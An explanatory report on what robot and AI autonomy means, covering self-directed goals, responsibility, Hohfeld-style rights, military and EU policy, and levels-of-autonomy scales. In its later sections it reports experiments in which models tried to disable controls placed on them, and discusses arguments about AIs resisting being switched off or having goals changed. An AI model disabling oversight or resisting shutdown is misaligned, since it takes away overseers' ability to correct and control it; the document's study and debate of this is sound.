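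However, the result depends on which circumstances one compares. The designer's contribution seems small if the same robot behaves differently in each of a hundred hospitals, but large if a hundred differently designed robots work in one hospital. Without a rule for choosing the comparison, people who disagree about the robot could each find a comparison that supports their view.

### Learning after release

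Hakli and Mäkelä don't think learning makes a robot autonomous, even when its designers can't predict the results, because the reward function guides what the robot learns.

Suppose two identical delivery robots keep learning after they leave the factory, and each receives a reward whenever someone thanks it. In one hospital the staff thank it for speed, and in the other for keeping quiet at night. After a year, one robot hurries and the other moves slowly and quietly. The designers chose neither habit, but they chose the reward that produced both, and neither robot can decide that thanks don't matter. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument works well for robots like these.

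It is less clear that every trained robot wants its reward. Many robots receive rewards only during training, so they have no score to maximise at work. Training leaves them with dispositions that scored well, and these needn't include a desire for the score. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that those dispositions also came from other people. But whether the dispositions are compelled depends on whether the robot could shed them, and the fact that it once had a reward function doesn't show whether it could.

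Under Mele's test, the robot must be able to make the change itself, so retraining by an engineer wouldn't count. A robot that chooses what to practise has a small part of this ability, since its choices affect what it later becomes. But the self-directed learners that researchers have built so far can't use it to change the standards by which they choose.

### A body that needs looking after

Roboticists and philosophers mean different things by autonomy, but the cognitive scientist Pim Haselager suggests that both could work on the question of what makes a goal one's own. His answer is a body that continually works to keep itself stable.

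A thirsty dog looks for water because it will die if its body can't keep its fluids within certain limits. Version 1 of the hospital robot drives to its charger when its battery runs low, but it has much less at stake. If the battery goes flat, a porter can plug the robot in a month later and it will work as before.

Some of the goals people consider most their own have little to do with bodily stability, and a hunger striker acts against it. A defender of Haselager's view could say that the body provides an agent's first goals and that others develop from them through experience and reflection. That is plausible, but then the body only helps explain where an agent's goals come from and can't be used to test whether a particular choice is the agent's own.

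Engineers could also build a robot that has to regulate its temperature, charge and wear, and breaks down permanently if it fails. Haselager's view doesn't exclude such a robot in principle. But if the designers chose which conditions it must maintain, one could ask again whether its goals really belonged to them rather than to the robot.

### Systems that make themselves

Living things do more than keep themselves within limits. A cell produces the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the cell needs to produce more membrane. If this activity stops, the cell falls apart, whereas a robot stays intact when someone switches it off.

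Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it can interact stably or flexibly with its surroundings, even if a designer decided what the system is. It has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains its own identity as a distinct thing. Version 1 has a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

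Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. The biologist Francisco Varela held that a system either produces itself or doesn't, but Froese and colleagues consider ways of grading constitutive autonomy too. One could rank systems from simple feedback, as in a thermostat, through the regulation of internal conditions to full self-production. Froese and colleagues concluded in 2007 that artificial agents had become more behaviourally autonomous since the early 1990s, while few researchers were working on constitutive autonomy. Much of the later progress in robotics, including vision-language-action models, has also been in behavioural autonomy.

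Froese and colleagues see a drawback in each idea. Many machines meet the behavioural requirements so easily that the word "autonomy" risks losing its meaning. The constitutive definition applies mainly to organisms, although it doesn't exclude artificial systems in principle, and some researchers are trying to create self-producing systems from chemicals.

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) argue that strong autonomy requires a self-generated identity. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that together create and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on others in the set and would tend to run down without them. If a designer has fully specified what a system is, and the system can't regenerate itself, it can follow only the laws in its design, however adaptable it seems.

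Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that designers should stop trying to build autonomy as a function and instead create the conditions, including suitable materials, in which an identity can form itself. This is their answer to the objection that nobody could build an autonomous robot, because a designer would have to specify something that has to specify itself.

Designers may have to do more to produce a robot that learns than one that always behaves the same way. Tuci, Quinn and Harvey used artificial evolution to produce a robot that could find a target with the help of a light. The light was next to the target in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot had to learn which situation it was in. When the researchers rewarded only finding the target, the robots ignored the light, always searched in the same way and succeeded half the time. The researchers then gave early generations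 an extra reward for approaching the light. Later generations evolved the ability to learn what the light meant, even though they no longer received the extra reward.

### An agent that gives itself orders

Di Paolo and Iizuka use two simulated agents to show the difference between building a function and creating conditions. One agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. It catches circles and avoids diamonds when an outside signal is 0, and does the reverse when the signal is 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

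Di Paolo and Iizuka then connected the signal to a small circuit inside the agent. The circuit oscillates until a shape comes into view, then settles on a high or low value depending on where it is in its cycle. The agent now catches some circles and some diamonds and avoids others of each. It seems to set its own goals, depending on both its internal state and its surroundings.

They don't accept this as autonomy. The circuit could work just as well from another room by remote control, so it is like a small operator inside the agent. The same objection applies to the tidy robot. If the designers moved the program that compares hunger with tidiness to a server in the basement, the robot would behave as before.

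The other agent is a simulated wheeled robot that can approach either of two lights, A and B. Its network has two preferred ranges of activity, one for each light. The network's connections change only when its activity leaves both ranges, and these changes tend to bring it back into one of them. Artificial evolution selected agents that approached each light while their activity was in the matching range.

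When the researchers presented both lights 100 times in different positions, one agent went to B for about the first 25 trials and then to A for about 35 before switching again. In the middle of such a period, it went to its preferred light almost regardless of where the lights were, but their positions mattered much more near a switch. No separate part of the network chose the goal, so no such part could be moved to another room.

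Di Paolo and Iizuka think this agent comes closer to autonomy but isn't yet autonomous. The researchers fixed its two ranges of activity, and its body is in no danger of falling apart. The lights matter to it only because artificial evolution selected agents that approached them. Other robots without a self-generated identity fail for similar reasons, but a future robot could succeed.

Even so, constitutive autonomy isn't the same as strong autonomy. A bacterium maintains itself, but it doesn't deliberate about what to pursue. It is also unclear why a robot would have to build its own body for its choices to be its own. A woman with an artificial heart that a company services every month still makes her own choices. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that an identity might form at other levels, such as patterns of behaviour, but leave open whether this can happen without physical self-construction.

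### Acting for reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) think AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence. A machine can be entirely free of human control without acting autonomously, just as a child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 isn't showing autonomy in arithmetic.

On one definition, an autonomous action is behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes, such as brain chemistry or electronic circuits, and by the agent's reasons. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups has physical causes and a reason, even if the reason is a poor one, while the hiccups themselves have only causes. Because the two explanations are compatible, the fact that someone built a robot's circuits doesn't prevent it from acting for reasons of its own.

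The rest of their argument is more controversial. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. Reasons that justify an action for one agent also justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting the same way.

Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens, and the sirens would save no time. The designer can't avoid this by writing a separate rule for each route and hour that applies too rarely to affect other drivers, because the reason is always to save time. Hooker and Kim conclude that the ambulance's reasoning is incoherent, and that unethical behaviour is never truly autonomous action.

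The connection between autonomy and reasons is much more plausible than the claim that an autonomous machine would have to be ethical, which goes too far. A fraudster who plans for months seems to act for reasons as much as anyone does, and his desire for money explains his lies even though they would fail if everyone told them. If his fraud isn't an action, it is also hard to see why anyone should blame him for it. Hooker and Kim can reply that he is to blame for not exercising his capacity for autonomous action. This explains the blame, but it still treats careful planning as a failure to act.

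To meet their standard, a robot would need to produce reasons for its actions and test whether those reasons were coherent. They regard a neural network's output as a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, so a robot that only turns images into movements would not qualify. They think building a robot that qualifies would be extremely difficult but perhaps possible in limited areas such as driving or household chores.

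Language models make part of this easier, since a robot can now state a reason for almost anything it does. But a reason it composes afterwards may have played no part in causing the action. To find out, one would have to check whether the robot acts differently when the stated reason no longer applies.

### Who is responsible for a blocked fire exit?

Suppose version 3, which adopts goals that nobody gave it, lines up its wheelchairs in front of a fire exit and a patient gets hurt. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that an agent is morally responsible only if it is at least somewhat autonomous, so whose choice it was affects who can be blamed.

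*Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) uses a theory of responsibility by Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism that leads to the action be moderately responsive to reasons and that it be the agent's own. An agent makes the mechanism its own partly by accepting responsibility for what it does.

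Battaglia argues that machines can't properly meet either condition, however advanced they are. Battaglia also draws on the philosophers Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom. Darwall thinks responsibility depends on people recognising one another as entitled to make demands and expect answers. Brandom thinks that someone who makes a claim commits to justifying it. Battaglia holds that AI systems produce outputs without recognising anyone or committing to anything.

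The condition about reasons doesn't seem to exclude machines in principle. One could test whether version 3 would leave the exit clear if told about the fire rules, or give up a chair that a patient needed. A robot that responded sensibly to a wide range of such reasons would meet at least much of the condition.

Ownership is harder to test, because a robot could generate an apology without accepting responsibility for anything. Being designed isn't enough to rule out ownership, since Fischer himself thinks a preprogrammed man's mechanisms can be his own. Battaglia gives good reasons to doubt that present systems take part in relationships of accountability, but those reasons don't show that no machine ever could.

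Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that any goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals of those its designers set, so responsibility stays with people. If a mental-health app overestimates a user's risk of self-harm because its designers wanted it to err on the side of caution, we have to examine their decision as well as the program. Popa would also consider the professionals who judged the app suitable for that patient.

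This fits present systems well. Popa extends it to artificial life forms that might one day reproduce, because the purposes of a research project would still explain why they existed. That extension is weaker, because a couple may have a child to keep a farm in the family without the child's goals becoming sub-goals of theirs.

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. How hard it would be to build one depends on the theory. Frankfurt's theory would require the designer to give the agent the right internal structure. The causal test in *Artificial Moral Agency* would also require that the designer not be the source of the agent's actions.

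If a robot meets the causal test, it could be harder to hold anyone responsible for an accident. The less the designers' choices explain why version 3 blocked the exit, the weaker the case for blaming the designers. But that doesn't make the robot responsible, because it might still be unable to respond to reasons or accept blame. Deery and Nahmias allow two agents to share responsibility if both explain an action equally well, though they expect such cases to be rare.

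## Who gives a robot the right to decide and act?

Even if version 3 of the hospital robot chose for itself to line up wheelchairs, the hospital could object that the robot had no right to move them. Strong autonomy requires the authority to carry out one's choices as well as the ability to make them. The difference is easy to overlook because most people acquire both as they grow up.

### Feinberg's four meanings of autonomy

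The philosopher Joel Feinberg listed four meanings of "autonomy" as applied to people, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote in their discussion of robots. The word can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character, or "the sovereign authority to govern oneself".

A woman who could run her own life but lets her brother decide everything has the capacity for autonomy but not the condition. Under a general anaesthetic she has neither, but she keeps her authority, so a surgeon may not take out her healthy kidney for someone else without her consent. A sensible fifteen-year-old may be able to decide where to live, but she lacks the authority because the law leaves that decision to her parents.

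Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) suggests that the capacity may be the basis of the other three meanings. That is plausible for people. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most adults have a basic level of autonomy, which protects them from others who would run their lives for their own good. Children lack it, so adults may make decisions for them. People don't reason this way about robots. If version 1 learned to open the drugs cupboard, the hospital would change the lock rather than conclude that the robot had gained a right to open it.

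The usual definitions of robot autonomy don't include authority. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform tasks without human intervention, while the operational autonomy of Kim and colleagues is a condition that depends on how much operators actually do.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

The computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues brought a similar distinction into engineering in the 2000s. They separated self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself and do its work without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control over what it does. Pfeifer and Scheier used "self-sufficient" more narrowly, to mean a robot that can keep itself running.

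A designer can raise a robot's self-sufficiency with better sensors or software, but only somebody in charge can decide how far it may direct itself. Problems arise when the robot's freedom doesn't match its self-sufficiency. A hospital trusts a clumsy robot too much if it lets the robot choose its own routes. Making a capable robot ask before every turn wastes most of its abilities.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe a robot's options as overlapping sets of actions. Possible actions are those it could actually perform in its present circumstances. Permitted actions are those that someone with authority allows, and obligatory actions are those that someone with authority requires. Version 1 might start a night shift like this:

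| Action | Possible | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ride the main lift | Yes | Yes |
| Enter the maternity ward | Yes | No |
| Ride the old lift, which has hand-operated doors | No | Yes |
| Carry linen to the fourth floor | Yes | Yes |

The robot is able to enter the maternity ward but isn't permitted to, and it is permitted to ride the old lift but isn't able to. Its options are the actions it is both able and permitted to take, in this case riding the main lift and carrying linen. An obligation narrows these options further. If the hospital requires the robot to deliver the linen before midnight, it can still choose a route but can't choose to wait by the main lift all evening. If the robot is obliged to do something impossible, it will fail, and if it is obliged to do something forbidden, somebody has given contradictory orders.

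Adjustable autonomy means changing how far a robot directs itself while it is working. Engineers also call this sliding autonomy or adaptive automation. In the systems Bradshaw and colleagues built, people write rules, called policies, that authorise, forbid or require an action, and separate software enforces them. This lets people change what a robot may do without rewriting the program that plans its actions.

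Suppose the night manager lets version 1 choose the order of its deliveries from 9 pm to 6 am, which widens the permitted set. At 2 am a fire alarm triggers a policy that forbids the robot to use the lifts and requires it to park against a wall, leaving it almost nothing to choose. The manager restores the earlier permissions when the alarm stops, and the robot's sensors and skills stay the same all night.

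This kind of permission works differently from a person's. A porter who knows that the maternity ward is out of bounds can still break the rule by walking in. Version 1 can't break the rule if the software blocks every forbidden action. No such block stopped version 3 from moving the wheelchairs.

### Hohfeld's four kinds of right

"Right" is itself ambiguous. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided rights into four elements, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines and illustrates as follows:

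- **Privilege.** A has a privilege to do something if A has no duty not to do it. Someone who finds a shell on the beach may pick it up.
- **Claim.** A has a claim that B do something if B owes A a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages.
- **Power.** A has a power if A can change someone's rights or duties, including A's own. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty he didn't have before.
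- **Immunity.** B has an immunity against A if A has no power to change B's rights or duties. The US Congress can't oblige citizens to kneel every day before a cross.

A privilege on its own protects very little. If two people on the beach are both free to pick up the same shell, whoever takes it first doesn't wrong the other. The finder would need a claim against others to stop them from interfering, and an immunity to stop anyone from abolishing that claim.

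A licence to drive or perform surgery gives its holder a privilege. People can also have rights over other people's rights. A captain, for example, has a power over the crew but no immunity against an admiral, who can relieve the captain of command.

### Which rights do the hospital robots have?

As the hospital's own rules treat them, the three robots compare like this:

| Kind of right | Version 1, which takes orders | Version 2, which chooses deliveries | Version 3, which sets its own goals |
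|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | To use lifts and wards | Also to leave some requests undone | None to move wheelchairs |
| Claim | None | None | None |
| Power | None | Only on the hospital's behalf | None |
| Immunity | None | None | None |

Staff have a duty not to kick version 1 or shut it in a cupboard, but they owe that duty to the hospital, which owns the robot and could scrap it. The robot itself has no claim against the staff, although it may appear to have one.

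Power is less straightforward. Suppose the hospital also lets version 2 restock the wards, and the robot orders 40 boxes of gloves from a supplier's website. The supplier now has a duty to deliver them and a claim to payment. The robot seems to have changed other people's rights and duties without anyone looking at the order. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows "electronic agents" to form contracts as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person being bound. The hospital therefore has to pay for the gloves and can sue if they don't arrive. The law treats the power as the hospital's, even though the robot's choice sets off the change.

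Even the word "privilege" is a little too strong. By Hohfeld's definition, anything that has no duties has every privilege. A storm has a privilege to flood the pharmacy only because it has no duty not to. If robots can't have duties either, version 3 has as much of a privilege to move wheelchairs as version 1 has to ride the lifts.

The natural solution is to treat the permission as belonging to people. "The robot may use the lifts" then means that the hospital has no duty to keep version 1 out of them. Today's robots therefore have at most a privilege that someone can revoke, and perhaps, strictly speaking, no rights of their own. Their actions can have legal effects on others, but the law assigns those effects to people and organisations.

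### Is permission enough if someone can withdraw it?

Authority can be worth having even if it can be taken away. A surgeon makes her own choices at work, although she could lose her licence. But a medical regulator has to give reasons for striking her off, she can appeal, and afterwards she still decides where to live and what to do instead. The hospital can withdraw all of version 1's permissions at any moment without giving a reason, and the robot then has nothing left to decide for itself.

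According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy*, people who claim autonomy over part of their lives deny that anyone else has authority over it, and regard any exercise of power there as illegitimate unless they authorise it. A patient who lets a doctor choose her treatment has given that authorisation. Version 1 has never authorised the hospital to direct it, but the hospital doesn't need its authorisation.

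The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, permission that someone can withdraw at will doesn't give a robot the authority that strong autonomy requires, even if nobody ever withdraws it. Version 2 could choose its deliveries for ten years without anyone overruling it and still have only delegated authority.

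Immunity from having a right withdrawn comes in degrees. A parliament can change almost any law, but it needs a majority and has to act in public, and in many countries a court can stop it. A robot could in principle have some immunity too. Suppose the hospital promised that version 3 could arrange chairs in the chapel corridor from midnight to five, and that it would withdraw this permission only if someone got hurt and a safety board agreed. Version 3 would then have something like the authority of a strongly autonomous agent within that corridor. But the promise would give it little protection unless somebody could enforce it on the robot's behalf.

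### Electronic persons and European law

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to "take decisions and implement them in the outside world", independently of external control or influence. The resolution calls this autonomy purely technological. Like strong autonomy, it involves making and carrying out decisions, but the definition covers neither the choice of goals nor the authority to act on them.

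The same resolution became famous for asking the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The main purpose was to make these robots responsible for repairing damage they caused, so the proposal was more about liability than freedom. The Parliament said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

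The resolution wasn't legally binding. According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), the Commission could refuse to follow the Parliament's recommendations but had to give reasons if it did. The Commission didn't take up electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution on AI liability whose draft rules started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

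The laws the EU has passed since then put duties on people and companies. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, override their output and stop them, but these requirements don't apply yet. A 2024 directive on product liability covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm that defects cause. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

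If version 3 pushed a wheelchair into a visitor, she could seek compensation from the hospital or the manufacturer, depending on what had gone wrong. She would have no claim against the robot, and it would have no money to pay her.

### Who authorises an autonomous weapon?

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This is close to weak autonomy, because the weapon chooses a target but does not decide whether to go to war.

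People authorise autonomous weapons at several points. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. Commanders and operators then decide whether to use a weapon in a particular operation. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

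The 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. A weapon can therefore have considerable freedom to choose but no authority of its own, since the legal permission to attack belongs to the forces that use it. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in a paper in Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (2012), discuss a simple rule for assigning responsibility. Under this rule, responsibility falls on the nearest person in the chain of command who decided on and authorised the robot's deployment, which avoids the need to trace every cause of an accident.

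CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS also argues that the definition should cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and not just the weapon. If one program picks out a target and another system fires at it, looking only at the second would miss much of the decision-making.

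According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated directive has to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Such a contract would bar a company from switching off a military system on its own initiative, even though the company built it and may know best how to do so. Congress was considering its own rules in the same month. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans.

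### Reasons to withhold full autonomy

Gros, Tessier and Pichevin wrote in 2012 that robots had autonomy of means but not of ends, because they weren't sophisticated enough to define their own goals and achieve them. People therefore saw robots as mere tools for lightening an operator's workload. The three also give a practical reason not to let armed robots set their own goals, even if they could. Control over a robot's goals is one of the main reasons for using it, so an army that wants robots to outperform human soldiers has little to gain by giving up that control.

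In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against fully autonomous AI. On their three-level scale, a system achieves objectives that others have set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as a system at the third level that works without responsible human oversight. They offer 12 arguments against it and reject the suggestion that a ban on it might be temporary.

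Their most serious argument is that an AI could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. Several others concern bad behaviour in existing systems. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which researchers strongly nudged advanced models to pursue a goal, and the models then tried to disable the controls placed on them. Other arguments concern security flaws, job losses and people's habit of trusting AI too readily.

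Many of these dangers don't depend on a system having its own objectives. A program that screens job applicants can be biased while doing exactly what its owner asked, and the models in the experiments were pursuing a goal researchers had given them. Adewumi and colleagues also cite a count of AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for seven years and then rose above 600 from early 2023. The count covers all kinds of AI, and the rise began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, when many more people were using AI and reporting on it. This evidence supports oversight of AI in general more than a special rule for systems that set goals.

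They answer those who see human involvement as a bottleneck by arguing that people who were removed would lose a meaningful contribution and some of their own autonomy. This is a reason to keep people involved even if the machine would do better alone, though a patient waiting for a drug might prefer to let the machine work alone. They also reject Hooker and Kim's argument that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, because humans are autonomous and often behave badly. Hooker and Kim would deny that bad behaviour is autonomous action, so this objection works only against someone who already rejects their definition of autonomy.

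Adewumi and colleagues take a less restrictive position than their paper's title suggests. They object to robots setting goals without oversight, so a robot could develop its own objectives as long as people could still step in. In this report's terms, they would allow it the capacity for strong autonomy but not the authority. But they leave developers to decide what oversight means in each case, which could range from a person approving every new goal to someone reading a log once a week.

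### Could some artificial agents hold rights?

In *Artificial agents among us*, by contrast, Laukyte (2017) starts from companies and other organised groups, which have legal rights even though they aren't human. Laukyte argues that if an artificial agent meets the conditions that justify these groups' rights, we should recognise it as having similar rights. It would have to act rationally, interact with other agents, be fit to bear responsibility and qualify as a person in the relevant sense. Its rights would suit its abilities and bring duties with them, so an agent with the right to make a contract would also have a duty to carry it out.

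The comparison with groups has a weakness. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that human groups always remain under their members' control, whereas a robot can act without continuous human control. When a company signs a contract, people have made the decision, and other people can remove them. Giving rights to a robot that decides alone would be a bigger step than giving them to a company, because the robot has no members to keep it in check. On the other hand, there is a better case for calling a decision the robot's own than for calling it a company's own.

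Whether a robot could hold rights also depends on what rights are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the will theory with the interest theory. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, as when a computer's owner decides who may touch it. Version 3 could perhaps use such control by letting some nurses move its chairs and refusing others. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, so version 3 could have one only if things could go well or badly for it. Scholars of *legal personhood* divide in a similar way. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) argues that idols and bodies of water can't hold claims, even if a legislature says they can, because they aren't valuable for their own sake. An AI would have to be valuable in that way to hold claims on its own account.

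The question can be settled one right or role at a time. The MIT Press Reader's *2020* mentions a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan to give household robots a right to privacy, which would protect the family's data without implying a right to vote. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* revisits a 1992 thought experiment in which the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked what the law would require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee. A trustee has extensive powers over property but must use them for someone else's benefit, so an AI trustee would have much more authority than version 3 without setting any ultimate goals of its own.

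Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AI should have rights because this would protect humans. They expect some future systems to pursue goals that conflict with ours, and argue that each side would then have reason to disable the other first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

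Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can trade. If trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, each gets 5 from peace and still only 4 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither gains by breaking the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace stable without guaranteeing that it begins. The argument assumes an AI that has its own goals, can make long-term plans and is strong enough to be worth bargaining with. It does not apply to version 1.

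An AI's rights to make contracts and own property would have to be hard to withdraw. If people could cancel its contracts and take its property whenever they liked, it would have little reason to rely on future trade. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore needs an immunity against such withdrawal, while Adewumi and colleagues want people to keep the power to intervene. The law could protect an AI's property and still let people stop the AI from hurting someone, much as it does with companies. The two positions conflict over whether people should be able to switch the AI off or change its goals simply because they no longer share them.

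## How are levels of autonomy graded?

Most robotics engineers have to decide how much of a job to leave to the robot. Many describe their answer as a level of autonomy, a step on a scale that ranks ways of dividing work or decisions between a person and a machine. The scales don't all rank the same thing, so a robot can be near the top of one and in the middle of another.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

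The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles from a distance when a computer does more or less of the job. They distinguished ten levels. In the short version given in Goodrich and Schultz's survey of human-robot interaction, they are roughly these:

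1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
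9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Suppose version 1 of the hospital robot, which takes its orders from staff, finds a corridor blocked and could use the service lift instead. At level 4 it suggests the lift, and at level 5 it takes the lift if someone agrees. At level 6 it sets off after 30 seconds unless someone objects, so a nurse too busy to reply has in effect consented. At level 7 it takes the lift and then reports doing so.

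From level 7 to level 9, the robot makes the same decisions, but people are told less about them. The scale therefore combines how much say people have with how much they know. It doesn't rank skill, so a robot that always picks the wrong lift could still be at level 10.

### Four stages of a task

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can be at a different level in each stage. Version 1 might, without help, detect a trolley and work out that the gap beside it is too narrow, then wait for a person to approve a detour before driving the detour by itself. A single grade for the whole task wouldn't show that the robot needs people only for the decision.

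The three intended their model to help designers decide what to automate. Designers should first consider the effects on the operator, who may lose track of the situation or get out of practice if the machine makes most of the decisions. They should then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The model is still in use. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of research on farm robots, applies a ten-point scale to the deciding and acting stages.

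According to Goodrich and Schultz, Miller and Parasuraman found autonomy scales most useful when applied to each subtask separately, and suggested that the grade for a whole job is an average of the grades for its subtasks.

### The procedure of Beer, Fisk and Rogers

In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted these ideas to robots that work around people. Their procedure starts with the choice of a task. Designers consider how much harm a failure would do, who would be accountable for it, and how complicated the surroundings are. They then decide which parts of sensing, planning and acting the robot should do, and check how far it can do them. Only then do they place the robot on a ten-point scale:

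| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The person senses, plans and acts |
| 2 | Teleoperation | The person controls the robot, which helps with some actions, such as gripping |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | The person controls the robot, which steps in to avoid a collision |
| 4 | Batch processing | The person sets the goals and plans, and the robot carries them out |
| 5 | Decision support | Both work on plans, and the person chooses one |
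| 6 | Shared control with human initiative | The robot does the task, and the person may step in if it has difficulty |
| 7 | Shared control with robot initiative | The robot does the task, and asks for help if it has difficulty |
| 8 | Executive control | The person gives a high-level goal, and the robot does the rest |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does the whole task while the person watches and can override it |
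| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot senses, plans and acts without intervention |

In version 1, the robot carries a drug to the fourth floor. The nurse sets the destination, and the robot plans the route, senses its surroundings and drives. This division of work corresponds to level 8.

The procedure requires a designer to name a task before naming a level, which prevents many vague claims. The order of the levels is less convincing. At level 8 the nurse can give a destination and leave, but at level 9 somebody has to watch continuously. A hospital with few staff might reasonably consider the level 8 robot more independent.

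### Adding the mission and the surroundings

A robot that works alone in an empty corridor has an easier job than one that works alone in a collapsed building. The framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, takes this into account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a working group of government laboratories, developers and users, which began meeting in 2003. In Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, the group describes a machine along three axes:

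- human independence, or how little the machine relies on people;
- mission complexity, which covers matters such as planning, collaboration and awareness of the situation;
- environmental complexity, or how difficult the surroundings are.

The ALFUS group first called its central idea "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". The new name is more accurate, because a score applies to a machine on a certain mission in a certain place. RoboticLab's online course text *Autonomy levels* explains that ALFUS is a model for combining the results of several tests, rather than a test.

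Scores on the three axes are difficult to combine because the ranking can depend on how the axes are weighted. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that version 1 gets 9 for human independence and 3 each for the complexity of its mission and surroundings, while a rescue robot in rubble gets 3 for independence, 7 for its mission and 8 for its surroundings. The rescue robot ranks higher on a simple average, with 6 to version 1's 5. If independence counts double, version 1 ranks higher, with 6 to the rescue robot's 5.25. Huang and colleagues discuss the weights among the framework's issues, along with the overlap between the axes.

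The volume that sets out the model is still version 1.0, from December 2007. The companion volume of definitions, which Huang edited, reached version 2.0 in October 2008. According to NIST's record of the definitions volume, the working group later became a subcommittee of SAE, an engineering society.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE also publishes J3016, the standard that sets out the six levels carmakers use. The current edition dates from April 2021. ISO publishes a technically equivalent ISO/SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which it had marked for revision by October 2025.

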